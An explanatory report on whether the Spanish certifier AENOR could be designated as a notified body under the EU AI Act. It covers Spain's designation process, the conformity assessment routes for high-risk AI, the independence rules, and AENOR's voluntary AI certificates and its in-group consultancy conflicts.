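# AENOR as a possible notified body under the EU AI Act, and how Spain designates such bodies

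## AENOR, AESIA and notified bodies: who does what

AENOR is a Spanish company that certifies products, services and management systems. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires some high-risk AI systems to pass a check by an independent "notified body" before anyone sells or uses them. AENOR looks like an obvious candidate for that work in Spain, but a member state must first assess it, designate it and notify it to the European Commission.

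Several Spanish organisations have related roles, and people often confuse them. UNE writes standards, and AENOR certifies against them. ENAC, the national accreditation body, checks that certifiers are competent. AESIA, a state agency in A Coruña, supervises AI systems.

### How EU product law works

The AI Act borrows its method from EU law on industrial products such as lifts, toys and gas boilers. Those laws set essential requirements in broad terms and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. *Standards and specifications* (2026), a Spanish government guide on administracion.gob.es, explains that European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC draft these standards under a mandate from the Commission. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a standard's reference, a manufacturer who follows that standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume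 the product meets the requirements the standard covers, which may be only some of those in the law. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who chooses another technical solution must explain in the product's technical documentation how it satisfies the law.

The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the product meets the requirements. For many products the manufacturer does this alone. The manufacturer must involve a notified body where lawmakers do not trust self-assessment, usually because a failure could hurt people. In both cases the manufacturer declares that the product conforms, takes responsibility for that declaration and affixes the CE marking. If a notified body had to take part, its identification number generally goes beside the marking.

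Any organisation that tests, inspects or certifies for others is a conformity assessment body. It becomes a notified body only for the particular EU law under which a member state has designated and notified it, so a body notified only for lifts cannot approve toys. The government guide treats the two terms as synonyms, but the difference matters for AENOR, which would need to be designated and notified under the AI Act specifically. A notified body may offer its services across the EU, according to administracion.gob.es (2026), so an AI developer in Spain could hire a notified body in Germany, or vice versa. NANDO, the Commission's public database, lists notified bodies.

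### From one association to two organisations

AENOR began in 1986 as the Asociación Española de Normalización y Certificación, a private non-profit association that wrote standards and certified against them. Spain had just joined the European Economic Community and, by AENOR's account, had to bring its standards and certification system into line with European practice. The association issued its first product certificate, the N mark, in 1987 and published its first UNE standard in 1989. In 1996 it became the first Spanish organisation to receive ENAC accreditation.

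AENOR once had a privileged place in Spanish regulation. For some products not covered by the EU's harmonised rules, royal decrees required official approval but in certain cases accepted an AENOR certificate of conformity with a standard instead, according to administracion.gob.es. Any control body with the right accreditation can now issue these certificates, so AENOR has to compete for the work.

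The joint arrangement ended in January 2017. The association kept standardisation and international cooperation and took the name UNE. A commercial company, AENOR Internacional, took over certification, inspection, testing, training and information services, the trade news site ESEFICIENCIA (2017) reported. UNE says that it is Spain's only standards body and that the industry ministry has designated it as such to the Commission. AENOR no longer writes standards but still sells more than half a million of them, from around the world, through its web shop, which is probably one reason the old confusion persists.

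UNE and AENOR remain linked after the split because UNE owns AENOR. UNE's *Informe Anual 2024* lists AENOR among the companies in its group and records that AENOR began paying UNE dividends that year, which help to sustain the standards work. The rating agency EthiFinance puts UNE's stake at 100 per cent.

At the top of the AENOR group sits a holding company, Corporación Confidere. It dates from 2001 and carried the name AENOR Internacional until its sole shareholder changed it in November 2023, according to Corporación Confidere's *Programa de Bonos Aenor 2025* (2025), a document for bond investors. Since January 2024 the holding has had three companies under it:

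- AENOR Confía carries out conformity assessment. It holds the group's ENAC accreditations for certifying products and management systems in Spain, so it is the likeliest applicant if AENOR seeks designation under the AI Act.
- AENOR Conocimiento runs training courses, distributes standards and sells consultancy, including on management systems.
- Cámara Certifica serves mainly small firms that want a certificate.

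A certifier and a consultancy thus share a parent, and any authority judging AENOR Confía's independence would have reason to look closely at that. Conformity assessment is still the group's core business and brought in 84.9% of its consolidated revenue in 2023. The group's revenue was €125.7 million in 2025, according to EthiFinance, and it employed 1,127 people in 2024, including 75 at a Chinese company in which it holds 49%.

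### ENAC and the meaning of "accredited"

ENAC accredits bodies such as AENOR Confía, formally confirming that they are competent for a defined task, which can be very narrow. ENAC's *Anexo Técnico Nº 01/C-PR272* (2024) is one of AENOR Confía's accreditation schedules, under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products. The eleven-page schedule lists the products the company may certify under it, including polystyrene insulation, kitchen sinks, copper pipe and fire extinguishers. For each product, it gives the exact technical standards that apply and the methods the certifier must use, such as auditing the factory's controls or testing samples from the production line. Each page also states that the accreditation may be modified, temporarily suspended or withdrawn.

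A buyer learns very little from knowing only that ENAC has accredited a company, because an accreditation for taps, for example, doesn't show competence in AI. ENAC supplies the evidence of competence, but a public authority then decides whether to designate and notify the company as a notified body.

### AESIA and its 2023 statute

AESIA is the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial. The government approved its statute on 22 August 2023 and published it in the official gazette on 2 September as BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023). AESIA is a state agency, a public-law entity with its own legal personality, assets and autonomy in its management. But the statute places it under the ministry then responsible for economic affairs and digital transformation, and makes the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI its president ex officio. Its seat is La Terraza, a building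 on loan from the city of A Coruña, which the Council of Ministers chose from among the candidate cities in December 2022.

All this happened before the AI Act existed. In the preamble, the government refers to the Commission's *proposal* for a regulation and explains that Spain is preparing for future duties. That may be why AESIA's tasks are so broad. It is to supervise AI systems, inspect them and impose penalties under European and national rules. It is also to promote test environments for new systems, advise companies and public bodies, and train people. The list of powers in Article 10 ends with a catch-all for any functions that later Spanish or EU law might add.

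The statute does give AESIA a role in certification, which causes misunderstandings. Article 10 charges the agency with creating a voluntary certification framework for private entities. Article 26 requires one of its departments to design and publish a certification scheme for AI systems, develop the procedures with specialised organisations, and monitor "certifying activity" and the people responsible for it. Successful applicants receive a quality seal, and AESIA's director can award them annual prizes. The wording suggests that AESIA would set the rules and supervise outside certifiers, who would issue the certificates. That arrangement would suit a company like AENOR.

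But the scheme is voluntary, and the government presented the seals as a form of supervision until the European rules took effect. A seal is not approval under the AI Act. The articles on AESIA's purposes, powers and certification department do not mention notified bodies or give the agency the job of assessing, designating or notifying them. Monitoring certifiers in a voluntary scheme is a legally separate power, though the two jobs sound similar. AESIA's present powers come from later rules, and the government's bill would give the designating role to a directorate of the digital ministry.

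### A Spanish notification: Applus+ and drones

AESA's *Notification of a Body in the framework of a technical harmonization directive* (2026), a two-page form about drones, shows what a completed designation looks like in another field. AESA (Agencia Estatal de Seguridad Aérea) is the aviation safety agency in Madrid. It is a different agency from AESIA, though their initials differ by only one letter.

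AESA used the form to notify LGAI Technological Center to the Commission's directorate-general GROWTH and the other member states under Regulation (EU) 2019/945 on unmanned aircraft. LGAI is a Barcelona company that trades as Applus+ and has the notified body number 0370. The form records the company's ENAC accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, and AESA confirmed on it that the accreditation covers the products and procedures in question. The last approval dates from 19 May 2026.

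The rest of the form lists the products in scope, which are drones of classes C0 to C6, a remote identification add-on and an accessories kit for class C5. AESA lists the same two procedures for each. In Module B, EU-type examination, the notified body examines the design and certifies that the type meets the law. In Module C, the manufacturer uses its own production controls to ensure that each drone matches the certified type. The drone regulation also allows Module H, full quality assurance, in which a notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's whole quality system. AESA's notification of Applus+ does not include Module H, so a drone maker who prefers it must use another notified body.

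Spain has no single office that notifies bodies under every law. Ministerio de Economía, Industria y Competitividad's *Notification of a Body in the framework of a technical harmonization directive* (2023) shows that a unit for industrial quality and safety notified the same Barcelona company for machinery in 2023. The company kept its number, although the law and the notifying authority were different. AI therefore needs its own notifying authority, which can't be inferred from AESA's role for drones or the industry ministry's role for machinery.

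### AENOR's existing notifications

AENOR is already a notified body for other products. NANDO is the official record, but AENOR also keeps its own list, *Acreditaciones y reconocimientos para las actividades de certificación, verificación, inspección y ensayo* (2026), dated 18 March 2026. It includes nine EU laws, but not the AI Act.

Some of the nine could still matter for AI. Annex I, Section A of the AI Act lists product laws. A body already notified under one of them may, on certain conditions, also check high-risk AI built into the products that law covers. Notifications under other laws don't allow this. The table compares AENOR's list with Section A as the EU adopted it in 2024, before the digital omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that amends the Act.

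| Product | Law that AENOR cites | In Section A (2024 text)? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Directive 2014/33/EU | Yes |
| Pressure equipment | Directive 2014/68/EU | Yes |
| Machinery | Directive 2006/42/EC | Yes |
| Gas appliances | Directive 2009/142/EC | Yes, through its successor, Regulation 2016/426 |
| Personal protective equipment | Directive 89/686/EEC | Yes, through its successor, Regulation 2016/425 |
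| Cableways | Directive 2000/9/EC | Yes, through its successor, Regulation 2016/424 |
| Hot-water boilers | Directive 92/42/EEC | No |
| Transportable pressure equipment | Directive 2010/35/EU | No |
| Construction products | Regulation 305/2011 | No |

Six of the nine fall within Section A, but three of those six, covering gas appliances, protective equipment and cableways, cite directives that the EU replaced in 2018. AENOR may hold current notifications under the new regulations and not have updated its list, or the old notifications may have lapsed. Until someone checks NANDO, lifts, pressure equipment and machinery are the safer basis for any claim that AENOR has a head start.

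The same document is easy to misread in other ways. AENOR lists an accreditation for marine equipment but no appointment as a notified body in that field. AENOR also gives 0047 as its notified body number, but that number comes from the Gulf states' standards organisation and has no force in the EU.

Medical devices are the most important gap in AENOR's notifications. They are in Section A, and AI is already common in them, for instance in software that reads scans. ENAC has accredited AENOR to certify device makers' quality systems under ISO 13485, but AENOR lists no appointment under the EU's medical device regulations. Its existing notifications would bring it AI work only where the AI is part of a product such as a lift or a pressure vessel. For a stand-alone AI system, AENOR would need a new designation under the AI Act.

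## 2024: which AI systems need a notified body, and what such a body must be

The value of an AI Act designation to AENOR would depend on how many AI systems need a notified body. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in June 2024, the few that do are some biometric systems and AI in certain regulated products. For every other kind of high-risk system, the provider itself checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

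### What counts as high-risk

Article 6, in the text that the Council of the European Union adopted together with the European Parliament, gives two ways for an AI system to be high-risk. One concerns products. The AI must be a safety component of a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must already require an outside body to assess the product. The other concerns uses, which Annex III groups into eight numbered areas:

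1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education
4. employment
5. essential services, such as credit, health insurance and public benefits
6. law enforcement
7. migration and border control
8. justice and elections

A system on this second list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider decides this itself, but must document the decision and register the system. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

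All high-risk systems must meet the same requirements, including risk management, training data quality, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 43 sets out who checks compliance.

### The routes in Article 43

For systems listed in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider checks compliance itself, without a notified body. Annex VI describes this procedure, called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its technical documentation against the requirements. It also verifies that how it designed the system and how it will monitor it after sale match that documentation.

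Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise this route because the provider assesses its quality system only once, whereas a notified body would audit it repeatedly. They work at Germany's national accreditation body, so they may favour outside assessment, but the gap is clear from the annex itself.

Providers of biometric systems may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII if they have applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission may adopt when suitable standards are not available. All other biometric providers must go to a notified body, including those that have applied only part of a standard, as the summary on the European Commission's *Article 43* page confirms. If the EU publishes a standard with a restriction, the provider needs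 a notified body for the restricted part.

In 2024 the Act had no harmonised standards or common specifications. If the rules had applied then, every biometric provider would have needed a notified body. As standards appear, fewer of these assessments will be compulsory, which makes them a difficult basis for a new line of business.

For AI in products under Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. The product's notified body may also check the AI if the authority that notified it has assessed its independence and its competence in AI. Vehicles, aircraft and the other products in Section B are outside this system, and the EU will write AI requirements into the laws for those products instead.

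Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body by applying harmonised standards. Under Article 43, if the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Article 6 makes AI in a product high-risk if the product law requires outside assessment. Read literally, this seems to exclude products whose manufacturers can avoid that assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argue that AI in these products is still high-risk, because otherwise the Article 43 rule would have nothing to apply to. Their reading makes AI in many more products high-risk, including toys and some boats, but it wouldn't necessarily bring notified bodies more customers, since those manufacturers could still rely on standards.

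### Four cases

A tool that sorts CVs and ranks applicants is high-risk, because point 4(a) of Annex III includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications". The exception for narrow tasks would rarely apply, since ranking applicants usually involves profiling them. Article 43 gives the provider only one route, internal control, so it couldn't get an AI Act certificate from a notified body even if its customers asked for one. It could buy a voluntary certificate, for instance against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for an organisation's AI management system, but that is not approval under the Act.

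Suppose a shopping centre wants cameras that pick known shoplifters out of a crowd. This is remote biometric identification under point 1(a), assuming that EU and national law allow the shopping centre to use it. The software's developer, not the shopping centre, needs the conformity assessment. If the developer has applied the standards in full, it may choose internal control. Otherwise, it must hire a notified body, which can be any in the EU with the right scope. AENOR could hope to win customers like this developer with a new designation. A face scan that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, like the one that unlocks a phone, doesn't fall under point 1(a).

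The police might want similar software to search recorded footage for a suspect. (Article 5 bans them from identifying faces live in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person.) The developer has the same two routes, but the Annex VII route works differently. For systems meant for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so a private body such as AENOR could not do this work. Police AI outside biometrics, such as a lie detector or a tool that rates the reliability of evidence, falls under point 6 and goes through internal control.

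The last case is software that looks for tumours on medical scans. It can itself be a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which is listed in Section A. That regulation classifies devices by risk and generally requires a notified body for the riskier ones. If this device needs one, its AI is high-risk, and the notified body for the device checks the AI requirements in the same assessment. If the manufacturer may assess the device alone, the AI is not high-risk on this ground. AENOR lists no appointment under the medical device regulations, so another notified body would do this work.

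The medical device rules also leave a gap, because most custom-made devices need no notified body, even in the riskier classes. Jacobs and colleagues point out that AI in these devices is therefore not subject to the high-risk requirements. Their example is custom software that informs a diagnosis where a mistake could kill the patient. They call for urgent correction, and the EU seems unlikely to have wanted this result.

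### A narrow market

Under the Act, biometrics is the only one of the eight areas in Annex III that offers work for a new AI notified body. Even there, public authorities assess police and border systems, and providers who apply the standards in full can choose internal control instead.

That leaves three kinds of biometric system: remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition. Article 5 bans some of these uses too. Nobody may sell or use AI to deduce a person's race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, or to read emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

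AI in products may well be the larger field, but companies that are already notified bodies for those products have first claim on it. The list of codes for the scope of a designation in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the digital omnibus on AI, shows the same pattern, with three codes for biometric systems, eleven for product laws and none for the rest of Annex III.

Demand for notified bodies could grow, because Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include those used for recruitment and credit scoring. The Commission must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

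### From application to identification number

Articles 28 to 39 govern designation and have applied since August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, designates, notifies and monitors the bodies. The state may delegate the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which in Spain would be ENAC. The notifying authority must have no conflict of interest with the bodies it assesses, and it may not perform conformity assessments or sell consultancy. The officials who decide on a notification must not have carried out the assessment.

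A company applies in the country where it is established, so AENOR Confía would apply in Spain. Its application must describe the assessment activities, the procedures and the types of AI system for which it claims to be competent. The company attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one, along with documents on any designations under other EU laws. AENOR could therefore use the documents from its designations for lifts and pressure equipment, though they would be stronger evidence of how it is organised than of its understanding of AI.

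Accreditation is optional, but a company without it must give the authority all the evidence needed to verify that it meets Article 31, and to keep verifying it afterwards. The Act doesn't specify an accreditation standard. The association of Europe's national accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065 because, according to Jacobs and colleagues, Annex VII involves assessing technical documentation as well as auditing a management system. ENAC has already accredited AENOR Confía under that standard, but would still have to assess the company's competence in AI separately.

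If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states through the Commission's electronic system. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. The company can start work as a notified body if nobody objects. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the company and the member states concerned, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. These articles set no deadline for the national assessment before notification, so the two weeks may be a small part of the total time.

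AENOR would keep its existing EU identification number, since each body has only one. The Commission would add AENOR to a public list of bodies notified under the Act. To add another type of AI system later, AENOR would have to repeat the application and notification steps.

### Monitoring, challenge and withdrawal

The authority continues to monitor the body after designation. If it has good reason to think the body no longer meets the requirements or is neglecting its duties, it must investigate without delay and hear the body's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The body then has ten days to tell its customers about the decision.

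Under Article 37, the Commission also investigates where there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence, and it can ask the member state to take corrective measures. If the state fails to act, the Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation.

When a notified body loses its designation, certificates that it issued properly stay valid for nine months if the national authority in the provider's country confirms that the AI systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body agrees in writing to take immediate responsibility for the systems. Finding a replacement could be difficult in a market with few notified bodies. A body that plans to leave the business must give at least a year's notice.

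### The tests in Article 31

Article 31 sets the requirements for notified bodies. The digital omnibus did not change them. The European Commission's *Article 31* page, which follows the Act as of 27 July 2026, marks no amendments.

Some of the requirements should be routine for an established certifier. The body must have legal personality under the law of a member state. It needs liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability. It must keep its customers' information confidential and make sure that its subsidiaries and subcontractors do the same. It must take part in European standardisation or keep up with the relevant standards, which should be easy for a company that UNE owns.

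A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its top managers or assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, though the body may use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations.

They must also avoid any activity that might compromise their judgement in the work for which the body is notified. Article 31(5) applies this "in particular" to consultancy, because a consultant who has helped a company prepare its documentation can't credibly judge it afterwards.

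It is less clear how far the bar extends within a corporate group. Article 31(5) applies to the body, its top management and its assessors, and does not mention sister companies. AENOR Confía could argue that its sister company AENOR Conocimiento, which sells consultancy, is a separate business. But Article 31 also requires an organisational structure and reporting lines that inspire confidence, and documented procedures that safeguard impartiality. An authority could reasonably give less weight to the formal separation than to who manages the two companies, whether they share staff, and whether one advises the other's customers on AI.

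Competence may be the most expensive requirement to meet. The body must have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and data computing, and of the Act's requirements. It may subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees, but the subcontractor must also meet the requirements of Article 31, and the notified body stays fully responsible. The notified body also needs enough in-house expertise to evaluate the subcontractor's work.

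### What the notified body examines

An Annex VII assessment has two parts. The provider must apply for each and declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must also inform each other of refusals, so a provider can't keep applying to new ones without their knowing about earlier refusals.

The first part is close to the work AENOR already does. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system, meaning the procedures the company uses to design, develop and test its AI. After approving it, the body audits the provider periodically and may visit the premises where the work takes place.

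The second part concerns the AI system itself and differs more from ordinary certification. The notified body examines the technical documentation, which describes how the system works, what data the provider used, how the provider tested it and how accurate it is for different groups of people. The body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data sets where its task requires this, remotely if necessary. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it.

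The body may access the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and given reasons for its request. The law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

If the system meets the requirements, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". Otherwise, it must refuse and explain why in detail. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The provider must also report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification.

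Few product laws prescribe a procedure like the one in Annex VII. The closest standard EU procedure is Module H1, a version of full quality assurance. Among the Section A laws, Jacobs and colleagues found it only in those on lifts and cableways. AENOR's list of notifications includes both fields, though the cableways entry may be out of date. Many other products can go through Modules B and C, in which nobody audits the quality system. The 2024 text added checks of the AI's documentation to those procedures but no quality-system audit, which the digital omnibus has since added.

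Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system. The provider can renew it for further periods of the same maximum length, each time after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal the body's decision.

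## 2024 to 2026: what AENOR has said and built

AENOR has made no known public statement that it wants to become a notified body under the AI Act, has applied or has succeeded. It sells several voluntary AI certificates, and its chief executive has discussed the Act in general terms. AENOR's own list of notifications does not include the Act, and in October 2026 its technology services included three AI certificates but no assessment under the Act.

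AENOR could still have applied without saying so, since the Act doesn't require applicants to make their applications public. A successful application would probably make the news, though. In March 2026 AENOR announced on its website that ENAC had accredited AENOR Confía as a verifier for emissions trading, and designation under the AI Act would be more newsworthy.

### The chief executive's interview

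AENOR came closest to stating an intention to become a notified body in an interview that its chief executive, Rafael García Meiro, gave to the Spanish trade publication Newsbook. The interview is undated, but its latest sales figures are for 2023, so it probably took place in 2024. García Meiro said that the Act requires providers to register high-risk uses, such as surveillance in prisons, and submit them to independent verification by companies "like AENOR".

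He was right about registration but wrong about verification for most high-risk systems, because providers check their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III. His prison example wouldn't bring AENOR any work either. If the surveillance system is high-risk but doesn't use biometrics, the provider checks it through internal control. If it recognises prisoners' faces, it may need an outside assessment, but a market surveillance authority would act as the notified body because authorities that carry out criminal penalties count as law enforcement under the Act.

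García Meiro evidently saw verifying high-risk AI as the kind of work AENOR does. He didn't say that AENOR planned to apply for designation, and he may have been thinking of a larger market than the Act creates.

He was more careful about AENOR's own certificates, saying that AENOR could not give a presumption of compliance with the Act and could only certify that companies were trying to do things well. He expected the European standards bodies to take several years to write a harmonised standard, and AENOR was using ISO standards in the meantime. He described the law fairly, and was more modest about what AENOR could offer than some of its marketing is.

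### Certifying an organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

AENOR launched its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in December 2024, according to the group's 2024 non-financial report, published with BDO's *Informe de Verificación Independiente del Estado de Información No Financiera Consolidado*. For this certification, auditors examine how an organisation manages AI, including its map of AI risks, its policies and code of ethics, and its dealings with others in the AI supply chain.

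One early client was Izertis, a technology consultancy. In AENOR's *Certificado del Sistema de Gestión de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), AENOR Confía certifies that Izertis has an AI management system that conforms to the standard. The scope is the development and deployment of AI based on machine learning, deep learning and large language models, at offices in Gijón and Madrid. The certificate runs for three years from 13 May 2025 and doesn't name any AI system, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether a particular Izertis product is accurate or fair. Two weeks later, AENOR's press release *Izertis se adelanta al futuro* (2025) made a broader claim, that the certificate vouches for the correct use, development and deployment of AI solutions.

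The energy company Moeve obtained the same certificate in March 2026. A headline in AENOR's *Areas, Sectors and Industries* adds the technology company GMV.

AENOR's web page for this service, *Artificial Intelligence Management*, lists "alignment" with the AI Act among the benefits. The audit may well help a client prepare, because the Act also requires providers to have a quality management system. But the certificate doesn't replace any part of the conformity assessment.

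It is unclear whether ENAC has accredited AENOR for this work. The text of the Izertis certificate names no accreditation body, but accreditation marks often appear as logos, so AENOR may still be accredited. A company can sell ISO certification without accreditation, although customers then have less outside evidence of its competence. At least one competitor, Bureau Veritas, announced in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) that Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, had accredited it for the standard.

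ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. UNE's *Information technology* page for the standard directs buyers to AENOR's shop. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 would give AENOR outside evidence of its AI expertise to include in an application to become a notified body, but it would cover only management systems.

AENOR's technology services in October 2026 did not include certification to EN 18286 either. This is the European quality management standard written for the AI Act, and certifying to it would prepare AENOR for notified-body work more directly than certifying to ISO/IEC 42001.

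### Judging a single use: ISO/IEC TR 24368

AENOR has also offered to assess whether a company is using AI ethically in a particular application, such as a chatbot, a self-driving vehicle or a credit-scoring tool. The assessment draws on ISO/IEC TR 24368, a technical report on ethical and social concerns about AI. As García Meiro acknowledged in the interview, nobody can certify against that report, so AENOR's auditors give an opinion instead, combining the report's principles with the main elements of ISO/IEC 42001.

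This is closer to the Act's approach, which also classifies AI by what people use it for. But the opinion has no legal effect. Credit scoring is generally high-risk under Annex III, and a provider that bought AENOR's opinion on its tool would still have to complete the internal control procedure.

In the 2024 report, García Meiro wrote that AENOR had almost finished a full certificate for the ethical management of specific uses, based on both documents. None of the three certificates in AENOR's October 2026 range had that name. AENOR may have merged the idea into its later certificate with Microsoft, since it had said their work together included an "ethical certification".

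### Certifying promises: "Commitment to Responsible AI"

The third service has the lowest entry requirements. AENOR wrote the rules itself, in a private specification called EP 40201:2025. AENOR's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Certification* explains that an organisation adopts a list of ten commitments on AI, some mandatory and some voluntary, and can adapt them to its strategy and risks. AENOR promotes the scheme as quick to deploy, especially useful to companies that deal with consumers, and a first step towards ISO/IEC 42001. It also says the scheme prepares clients to comply with the Act.

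The first client was Red.es, a public body that promotes digitalisation and belongs to Spain's digital ministry. AENOR's *Certificado de Conformidad Compromiso con la IA Responsable* (2025) is dated 23 December 2025 and covers commitments on buying, developing and using "any" AI system within Red.es's remit. AENOR (2026) announced the certificate on 10 February, mentioning commitments to write an AI policy, protect data and privacy, keep humans in charge and minimise greenhouse gas emissions, among others.

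These are reasonable commitments for a public body to make. But the client helps choose them, whereas a provider under the Act must meet every requirement that applies to its system. This scheme is therefore probably the least useful as preparation for notified-body work.

### Certifying AI agents: the Microsoft scheme

AENOR's newest AI certificate is the one that comes closest to assessing a product. It covers AI agents that a company builds with Microsoft's tools, and AENOR developed the specification with Microsoft. Indra Group (2026), a Spanish defence and technology company, announced on 13 July that it was the first in Spain to obtain the certificate.

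AENOR certified two of Indra's agents, made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents. One helps new employees settle in, and the other helps Indra check its IT service management against another ISO standard and make improvements. From these descriptions, neither looks like a high-risk system.

AENOR assessed Indra's method for developing agents and how Indra had applied it to these two. Under that method, Indra defines requirements, prepares data, configures the agent, tests it in a pilot with the people concerned, and maintains it after release. AENOR also looked at version control and whether Indra kept objective evidence of each step. A notified body would want to see much of the same evidence in a provider's technical documentation.

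The differences are large, though. A notified body must judge the finished system as well as the process behind it, and Indra's account doesn't mention AENOR testing the agents independently or examining the data behind Microsoft's models. Indra's project leader, Carmen Bauset, said that with agents and general-purpose models, control lies more in the process than in the algorithm, which may be a sensible view for a company building on someone else's model.

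### What AENOR could offer as a notified body

AENOR's main strength is its auditors. The group reported more than 500,000 hours of auditing in 2024. García Meiro said 80% of the auditors were on the company's own payroll. A notified body needs permanently available staff, so AENOR would have less to change than a company that relied mainly on freelancers.

Some of this experience is relevant to AI. More than 600 organisations hold AENOR certificates in information technology, including for information security. Cybersecurity is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AENOR also certifies the quality of software products, as well as auditing management systems. On paper, it could adapt fairly easily to reviewing an AI provider's quality management system.

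Assessing the AI system itself would be harder. The group's laboratory tests food, cosmetics, packaging and similar products, and that experience is of little use for testing a face-recognition system. AENOR would need its own machine-learning specialists even if it subcontracted the tests, and there is no public evidence of how many it has. Its AI certificates alone show plenty of experience in judging how companies manage AI, but much less in measuring how well a system works.

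### Consultancy in the same group

AENOR has had to reorganise before to keep certification separate from consultancy. In December 2022 the group bought Prysma, whose two companies are now AENOR Confía and AENOR Conocimiento. According to Corporación Confidere, the purchase created an incompatibility under the ISO 17000 series of conformity assessment standards. To resolve it, the group divided its own certification and consultancy businesses between the two companies.

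AENOR Conocimiento now sells advice on AI. It offers to help clients anticipate regulation and prepare for the European rules, according to AENOR's *Organization committed to the responsible use of AI*. The service has almost the same name as the specification behind the "Commitment to Responsible AI" certificate, so one company in the group appears to prepare clients for a certificate that another issues. AENOR also runs a course on internal audits of AI management systems.

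AENOR's *Declaration of Impartiality* acknowledges that consultancy within the group is a potential threat to impartiality and describes AENOR Confía's safeguards. Where regulatory restrictions apply, AENOR Confía waits at least two years after the consultancy ends before assessing the same client. It also promises not to suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper for clients of its sister company. Everyone who works for it must sign a code of ethics, and an impartiality committee oversees the arrangements. The committee ratified the declaration in November 2023, a year before AENOR launched its ISO/IEC 42001 service.

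AENOR explains on the consultancy page that the two-year wait applies to management-system certification and to product certification schemes that include an assessment of the client's management system. An Annex VII assessment includes one, so AENOR's rule should cover it. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management-system certifiers, a wait of at least two years is a recognised safeguard. But the AI Act sets no waiting period, and an authority could ask for more.

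If AENOR Confía became a notified body and advised the developer of a face-recognition system on its technical documentation, it would breach Article 31's rule on consultancy. If AENOR Conocimiento gave the advice and AENOR Confía assessed the system a month later, the company would break its own rule and find it very hard to defend its independence under the Act. If the gap were two years, the case would be less clear and might depend on whether the developer was still using the documents AENOR Conocimiento had helped write.

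Selling a standard or teaching a general course carries less risk, because neither involves advising a particular developer on its system, as long as the trainer doesn't work with the client's own documents. Having already certified a developer to ISO/IEC 42001 shouldn't disqualify AENOR either, since auditing a company is not consultancy.

The overlap in leadership may concern an authority more than the services do. García Meiro is chief executive of both AENOR Confía and the holding that owns the consultancy. In early 2025 the heads of the two business lines sat on the same management committee. The chair of AENOR Confía's impartiality committee was also vice-chair of the holding's board. Such overlaps are not unusual in a corporate group and don't automatically breach the Act, but the independence rule also covers top managers.

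The group also has a commercial reason to bring its two business lines closer together. Its strategy for 2024 to 2029 includes offering clients combined solutions from both and supporting them from the start. Training, standards and consultancy grew from 15.1% of revenue in 2023 to 22.2% in 2024. If AENOR applied to become a notified body, it would have to show that this plan excludes the companies whose high-risk AI it assesses.

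### The Microsoft connection

García Meiro said in the *Newsbook* interview that AENOR's auditors had been trained, under an agreement with Microsoft, to search Microsoft's tools and check that the use of AI had definite limits. Assessors have to understand the technology, and its maker is well placed to teach them, so the training alone wouldn't breach the independence rule.

Developing a certificate with Microsoft is a closer relationship and could create conflicts of interest. AENOR would be judging a business partner if it assessed a high-risk system from Microsoft, and a partner's competitor if it assessed one from Google. The issue could arise even with a small Spanish developer if its product ran on Microsoft's software. How serious this is would depend on the terms of the partnership, such as whether Microsoft pays AENOR or benefits from sales of the certificate.

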